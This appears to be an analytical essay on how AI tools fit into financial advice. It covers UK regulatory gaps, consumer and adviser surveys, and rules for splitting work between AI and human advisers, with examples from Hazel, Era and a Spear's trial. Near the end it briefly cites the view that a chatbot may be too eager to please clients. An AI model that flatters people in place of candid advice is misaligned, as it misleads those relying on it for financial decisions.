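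According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulatory perimeter for AI and advice may eventually have to change. He pointed to tools that give general information but no individual recommendations, which are unregulated. Parliament sets the perimeter, so it would decide whether to bring those tools inside it. Existing rules may already cover a chatbot that makes individual recommendations, in which case the FCA would have to decide whether to enforce them.

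People already use these tools for financial decisions. For the Mills Review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK account holders in April 2026. Among those who do at least one financial task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% had used AI to help. The figure was 20% among people who review investments and 16% among those who plan their tax. The Paypers reports that 80% of 18- to 40-year-olds who are fairly new to investing have turned to AI for help with it.

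About 26% of people in Yonder's survey agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among those who used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. One in five of those users had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements.

Only 40% of all respondents knew that they would have no formal route to recourse if a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice went wrong. The other 60% either believed that some protection existed or did not know, so many people cannot take the lack of protection into account when they choose between a chatbot and an adviser. In the FCA's focus groups, many participants assumed that safeguards were already in place.

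The widow has much more protection if she uses an authorised firm than if she uses an unregulated chatbot. If the firm recommends an unsuitable fund, she can complain to the firm and then to the ombudsman. If she follows the same recommendation from the chatbot, she may have to argue under general consumer law that the service was defective, against a company whose terms probably disclaim financial advice. According to Mills, the Law Commission has found that how well consumer law works against AI-related harm can depend on the context.

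Authorised firms complain that the gap is also unfair to them. The UK now lets them offer targeted support, recommendations designed for groups of people with similar characteristics. They say this doesn't allow them to go as far as a chatbot that tailors its answer to one person. If the widow's bank can tell her only what often suits people like her, while ChatGPT discusses her own holdings, she may prefer ChatGPT even though it gives her less protection.

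In his July report, Mills recommends that the FCA review general-purpose AI outside the perimeter, including how the advice rules apply to a conversation, within three to six months. He also suggests seeking wider powers over activities outside the perimeter. Rathi told the committee that the FCA would use its existing powers fully before asking for new ones. The Paypers reports that the FCA has taken six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The exception is a new public-interest service to improve people's financial capability, for which the FCA will build on existing projects.

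For now, the FCA is asking AI providers for clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers. A good disclaimer could tell people that they have no recourse, which most of them do not know, but it would not improve the advice. A client who sees the same warning on every answer may stop reading it, so it would probably work better just before the chatbot recommends a specific transaction. People seem to value actual protection more than disclaimers. When the survey asked what would make them more willing to use AI for their finances, respondents most often chose clear protections if something went wrong (32%).

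If regulation covered every chatbot that discusses money, providers might refuse all financial questions, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose free explanations that are often useful. A narrower rule could apply when a system uses someone's personal information to recommend a specific investment, or when it can carry out the transaction. The second condition would cover AI agents, whose mistakes can cost a client money before she has read the recommendation.

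The present regulatory perimeter already affects products such as Meta's AI agent, Muse. When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November 2026, it could renew car insurance and make purchases but could not read users' bank balances or investment holdings to give personalised guidance, as it can in the United States. *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. The delay protects users from unregulated advice based on their accounts. However, a provider can stay further from the perimeter by giving its system less information about the client, and a user who asks Muse about her pension anyway will get an answer that isn't based on what she owns.

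## Where firms and advisers draw the line

Since regulators leave most of the choice to firms, advisers and their suppliers have proposed their own lines between AI and human work. Some draw the line by the consequences of a step, others by the kind of task, the stage of the work, or who the client is. Most of them have a financial interest in where the line falls, so both their rules and their reasons for them need checking.

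### Consequence, stage and client

Arista bases his rule on the consequences of each step. AI may do whatever it is able to do up to the moment of execution, but an adviser must first check any step that creates a tax position, transfers wealth or modifies a structure. He named three other safeguards to Burroughes: a list of approved tools, a ban on entering privileged or sensitive information into consumer tools that train on it, and the same scrutiny of AI suppliers that family offices give to trust companies.

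Tsipursky divides the work by stage. In the preparation zone, AI gathers material, compares scenarios and writes drafts. In the validation zone, a named professional checks the evidence behind any claim that could change a recommendation. Some cases then go to a higher level of review, including those with a material tax or legal implication, incomplete data, a conflict between the client's objectives and the proposed action, or an automated action that could move money. Unlike Arista's scheme, his can therefore stop a small step when data is missing.

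A third approach assigns each client as a whole to people, AI or a mix of both. The World Economic Forum's *AI, wealth management and trust*, which gives its author's views, not the Forum's, predicts three models of advice: bespoke human advice for select clients with complex needs, a semi-autonomous mix of people and AI, and fully automated AI agents. This is a market forecast, but a firm could easily use it as a rule for assigning clients.

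### Tasks that advisers would never delegate

In the best-known survey of where advisers draw the line by task, 26% said they would never delegate product selection to AI, 23% said the same of portfolio recommendations and 20% of suitability analysis. Red Zone Marketing surveyed 783 American advisers between 27 March and 7 April 2026 for InspereX (2026), a company that distributes bonds, structured products and funds through advisers.

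The percentages look low for such important tasks, probably because of how the question was asked. InspereX's press release also gives 6% for meeting notes. InvestmentNews' *For most advisors, AI turns from threat to competitive necessity* (2026) adds 25% for client communications, which the release omits. The five figures add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each adviser could pick only one task. If so, the other 74% simply picked a different task, which doesn't mean they would let AI select products.

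Some of the answers also seem inconsistent with what advisers do. Among those who use AI, 73% reported gains in client communication, the second most protected task on the list, and 74% reported gains in research. RTInsights' *The Limits of AI in Financial Advisory Transactions* (2026) asks how much that research overlaps with product selection. If a program screens about 5,000 funds and shows the adviser three, she makes the final choice, but the program has already rejected the rest. A firm can therefore keep a task on its reserved list even after software has taken over most of it.

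The *2026 Connected Wealth Report* (2026), from the software company Advisor360°, reports an autumn 2025 survey of 300 American advisers on which tasks AI should complete without their review. Routine client messages were chosen by 34%, but rebalancing portfolios and executing trades by only 8%. A quarter wanted to review everything. Advisor360° describes the tasks that advisers hand over as "administrative and reversible", so advisers may be choosing tasks partly by their consequences. But most rebalancing trades are reversible too, and few of these advisers would let AI make them without review.

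### Three requests

Suppose a shop assistant with $15,000 asks which index fund to buy in her retirement account, a widow asks for a comparison of two draft trust deeds, and a bus driver who has inherited $30,000 of shares tells an AI agent to give them to his disabled brother.

| Line drawn by | Which fund to buy | Comparison of two deeds | Gift of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | AI | AI | Adviser |
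| Task | Adviser | AI | AI |
| Stage | Adviser | AI | Adviser, with extra review |
| Client | AI | Adviser | AI |

No request gets the same result under all four rules. The task rule lets the gift through because the published answers cover investment and office work, not gifts, trusts or wills. The client rule also lets it through because the bus driver has little money, although his request is the only one that could do permanent harm. A gift made directly to his brother might end the brother's means-tested benefits.

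The widow gets an adviser under the client rule, but the rule doesn't specify which parts of the work a person does, so that adviser may well ask AI to compare the deeds.

In these three cases, the consequence rule brings in the adviser where a mistake would do the most harm, but it brings her in late. If the comparison omitted that one deed lets the trustees exclude the son, the widow may have chosen that deed before the adviser sees anything. An adviser who reviews only the chosen deed may find it sound, so she should also see the rejected one and ask why the widow rejected it.

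### Three advisers and a £100 million founder

The third approach reserves clients such as a founder about to receive £100 million for human advisers. For its 2026 trial, Spear's gave this case to several language models, including ChatGPT 5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the three advisers who judged the plans found much to admire. Claude gave Valbonesi a 24-page document with charts, tables and a prioritised action plan, and he thought he could learn from it. His own bank would normally supply four bullet points. Jopp challenged the models' return assumptions and found some of their replies thoughtful. He suggested using the models to test advice a client has already received.

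Besides offshore bonds and loan trusts, Valbonesi missed annuities, gilts (British government bonds) and the products of NS&I, the state savings bank. NS&I limits how much each person can hold, so its products could hold only a small part of £100 million. Gilts matter more to a rich taxpayer because gains on them are free of capital gains tax.

Jopp's complaint that the growth projections ignored withdrawals is the most serious. If the founder invests £60 million at 5% a year and takes out £2 million at the end of each year, he will have about £126 million after 30 years. A projection that ignores the withdrawals shows £259 million.

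All three advisers also said that AI lacks a human feel for the client. The trial could not test this because the founder was only a scenario, so there was no family to get to know or body language to read.

Three opinions are weak evidence, and these three conflict. Grosoli thought the models covered each topic in considerable detail, while Valbonesi thought they covered a bit of everything without depth. The advisers also knew that AI had written the plans, and they had no human plan for the same founder to compare them with. A fairer test would mix plans written by people and by AI for, say, 20 clients, hide who wrote each one, and count the errors.

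### Hazel and the fall in wealth managers' shares

In February 2026, Altruist added tax planning to Hazel, its meeting-notes tool. Altruist provides software to independent advisers and acts as their custodian, holding their clients' assets. According to Altruist's *Hazel can now transform complex returns into personalized tax insights in minutes* (2026), the feature reads a client's tax return, payslips, account statements, emails and meeting notes, and helps the adviser build a tax strategy from them. The adviser can then change an assumption, such as the date of a house sale, and immediately see the effect on projected tax.

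Altruist states that neither it nor Hazel provides tax advice, which leaves the adviser to answer for it.

ThinkAdvisor's *Altruist Adds Tax Planning Tools Within AI Platform Hazel* (2026) reported that the news had "apparently" triggered a sell-off in wealth managers' shares. McKinsey's *The signal in the sell-off* puts the loss at more than $20 billion in the next trading session, but BCG's *2026 Global Wealth Report* (2026) puts it at more than $140 billion.

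Most of the gap probably arises because McKinsey and BCG measured losses over different periods. McKinsey reports that the losses had passed $100 billion three weeks later, which is much closer to BCG's figure. BCG gives no dates and refers only to "a handful" of firms, so it may also have counted different companies. The $20 billion figure is the better measure of the reaction to Hazel, because over three weeks share prices also respond to other news, and McKinsey describes the fall as part of a wider drop in the value of software companies.

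It is also unclear what frightened investors. The usual explanation is that cheap tax planning threatens advisers' fees. *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026), a column on advisers' software, suggests instead that investors saw Altruist as a serious competitor to the established custodians. Altruist makes nearly all its money as a custodian for advisers, so it would be unlikely to launch a product to put them out of business. By the time the column was published in March, shares in Schwab and LPL, both custodians, had fallen more than 12% and 22% respectively.

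This explanation fits the product better, though advisers can use Hazel without moving their clients' assets to Altruist, which reduces the threat. Under either explanation, the share prices reflect guesses about future profits and are not evidence that Hazel's tax plans are right or that a client could safely use them without an adviser.

### Firms with no adviser in between

Other firms already let software deal with the client directly. Wealthfront had $94.1 billion on its platform at the end of January 2026, including cash accounts and managed portfolios (Wealthfront, 2026). Its *Form CRS*, the summary that American firms must give retail customers, describes automated tax-loss harvesting, in which the program sells holdings at a loss to reduce the client's tax.

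Taken literally, Arista's rule would require an adviser to review each of these sales before it goes through. Under a more sensible reading, a qualified person would approve the program and its limits, then check samples of its work.

Era, a San Francisco start-up, goes further. InvestmentNews' *No advisors, no problem?* (2026) reports that the company registered with the SEC in March 2026 to give advice through AI, with no human advisers dealing with clients. It had five full-time employees and did not yet manage any assets. Clients choose from preset portfolios and can let the software move money between their accounts, within permissions they can change or withdraw at any time.

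According to Era's *Form CRS*, the firm monitors investments and gives continuing advice but has no discretion to buy or sell, and the client makes "the ultimate decision". By August, however, its website described its advisory services as "discretionary and AI-assisted". If both descriptions were accurate when written, Era gained discretion to trade for clients within about five months. Era also warns on the website that the services are no substitute for personalised advice, although its chief executive, Alex Norcliffe, had told InvestmentNews that the firm was for people priced out of personalised wealth management.

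PortfolioPilot offers advice without taking over the account. Its operator, an SEC-registered adviser, accepts that it owes PortfolioPilot clients a fiduciary duty. According to PortfolioPilot's *Compliance*, the service is for self-directed investors, who receive up to three tailored recommendations a month.

Origin draws its line at complexity. Its *AI Advisor Disclaimers and Limitations* claims that the AI Advisor consistently scores over 95% on mock exams for financial planners, but accepts that it cannot replace a professional in "complex or high-risk scenarios". Its *AI Disclaimer* makes clients solely responsible for consulting tax or other human professionals. Clients therefore have to recognise that a case is complex, and they may not. Landsman's clients did not see why a charitable trust was wrong for them, and the bus driver probably thinks that giving shares to his brother is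 simple.

### Fees on the human side

Advisers have a financial reason to want a person in charge. McKinsey puts the usual American fee for relationships of more than $1 million at about 1.04% a year, and says it has barely changed since 2019. On $2 million, that is $20,800 a year, enough to pay for 69 reviews at $300 each. The fee also covers other work, including managing the portfolio and talking clients out of selling in a crash. But McKinsey expects the savings from AI to go first to firms, as lower costs and greater capacity, with no automatic discount for clients. An adviser who lets Hazel write the plan but keeps final approval could earn the same fee for much less work.

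A financial motive is a reason to look at what advisers do when AI is not the rival, though it does not make the rule wrong. InvestmentNews' *Advisors lean on outsourced models as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports research by the firm Escalent in which advisers are increasingly giving up building portfolios themselves. If they use an outside supplier's model portfolio, it is hard to believe that the choice of holdings depends on their personal knowledge of each client. They can fairly reply that they still decide which model suits whom, but that is a narrower claim than the survey answers suggest, and software can already do part of that job.

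Clients can also now use AI to check whether an adviser is acting out of self-interest. Arista told Burroughes that some clients hide their use of AI to see whether the adviser reaches the same conclusion, and others ask it for a second opinion on advice they have already received. An adviser who disagrees with the AI now has to explain why, even if she is right. A firm could reduce the conflict of interest further by charging separately for reviewing a trust or a gift, so that clients can see what the adviser's review costs.

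### Clients who cannot afford a person

Norcliffe's main argument for Era is that there are too few human advisers. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but McKinsey also projects a shortage of 90,000 to 110,000 advisers in the United States by 2034. BCG cites research suggesting that one person can maintain about 150 meaningful relationships. If each missing adviser would have served 150 clients, a shortage of 100,000 would leave 15 million people without one. BCG expects AI to let each adviser serve more than 150 clients, which would narrow the gap.

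The cost of human review depends on which decisions require it. Suppose a firm has 10,000 small clients and each review costs $300. If an adviser must approve every choice of fund, and each client makes one a year, the firm spends $3 million a year, or $300 per client. Reviewing only irreversible steps, which one client in 100 might take each year, would cost $30,000, or $3 per client. The firm could add that $3 to every client's annual subscription, so that no client taking such a step has to choose between paying $300 for a review and going without one.

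The access argument is therefore a good objection to the task rule, but it has little force against a narrow version of Arista's rule. It is strongest against dividing clients by wealth, because a client with $30,000 can lose all of it in one irreversible step.

### Lines based on what AI cannot do

Many advisers defend their line by pointing to something AI does badly. BCG notes that two years ago firms did not consider language models reliable enough to use with clients, whereas AI now drafts financial plans and carries out complex workflows with little human help. Hazel has changed quickly. In September 2026, less than seven months after the tax feature, Altruist (2026) launched an agent that also covers retirement, investments, cash flow, insurance and estate planning. Altruist says separate calculation programs produce every figure, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of language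 models in tax work.

Software can now draft estate plans, so a firm that reserved this work for people because software couldn't do it would need another reason. Some reasons for keeping a person in charge last longer, because a better model does not make a completed gift easier to recover or release a trustee from her duty to decide.

If a firm draws the line based on AI's present weakness, it should decide in advance what evidence would move that line. Tsipursky suggests starting with a single workflow and studying two weeks of human corrections before expanding it. Two weeks is long enough to find common faults, such as out-of-date product details, but too short to find rare ones reliably. If the workflow handles 50 cases a day and one case in 1,000 contains a serious error, the firm has about a 61% chance of seeing none in ten working days.

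### Advisers' replies: accountability and trust

Advisers can argue that they should keep the final say because they are accountable for the advice, however good AI is. In the Advisor360° survey, 93% of advisers wanted the final say over advice when they use AI, which the company attributes to their and their staff's continuing accountability for it. McKinsey similarly argues that rich clients are really paying for judgement that someone takes responsibility for.

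This argument has some merit, because a named adviser can explain her reasons to the client's family and can lose her licence. But firms are accountable for automated advice too, and Norcliffe accepts that Era owes its clients the usual fiduciary duty. The more practical worry is whether the firm could pay for a serious mistake. Era had raised $9.1 million when it registered, and a few large claims could use that up. A small human firm might have the same problem, so insurance and capital matter at least as much as the presence of an adviser.

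More survey evidence supports the reply based on trust. In Janus Henderson's *Investor Survey* (2026), 72% of respondents cited a lack of trust in AI-driven recommendations. McKinsey reports that nearly 80% of affluent households still prefer a human relationship. Tsipursky cites an HSBC survey of more than 600 well-off investors in Singapore, 76% of whom use AI for finance and investment but still want an adviser to confirm the decision. However, the World Economic Forum article cites an Ontario Securities Commission study, which found that investors may be just as receptive to advice from AI as from a human.

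These preferences are a good reason to offer clients a human adviser, but a weaker reason to require one for clients who would rather not pay for it, because human involvement can increase trust without improving the advice, as it did at the German savings bank.

A better reason, from Burroughes, is that a trusted adviser tells clients what they do not want to hear, while a chatbot may be too eager to please. Good advisers do this, but the amateurs in Powdthavee's experiment were worse at it than the models, so advisers would have to show that they do better.

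Advisers who rely on trust also tend to be less open about their use of AI than investors expect. In the Janus Henderson survey, 79% of investors expected full transparency about it. Of the advisers who responded to Advisor360°, 21% raise the subject themselves, 49% wait for clients to ask and 30% do not discuss it at all. Arista, by contrast, recommends that when a client brings in a memo written by AI, the adviser read it with them and show them where it is right, where it is wrong and why the difference matters.
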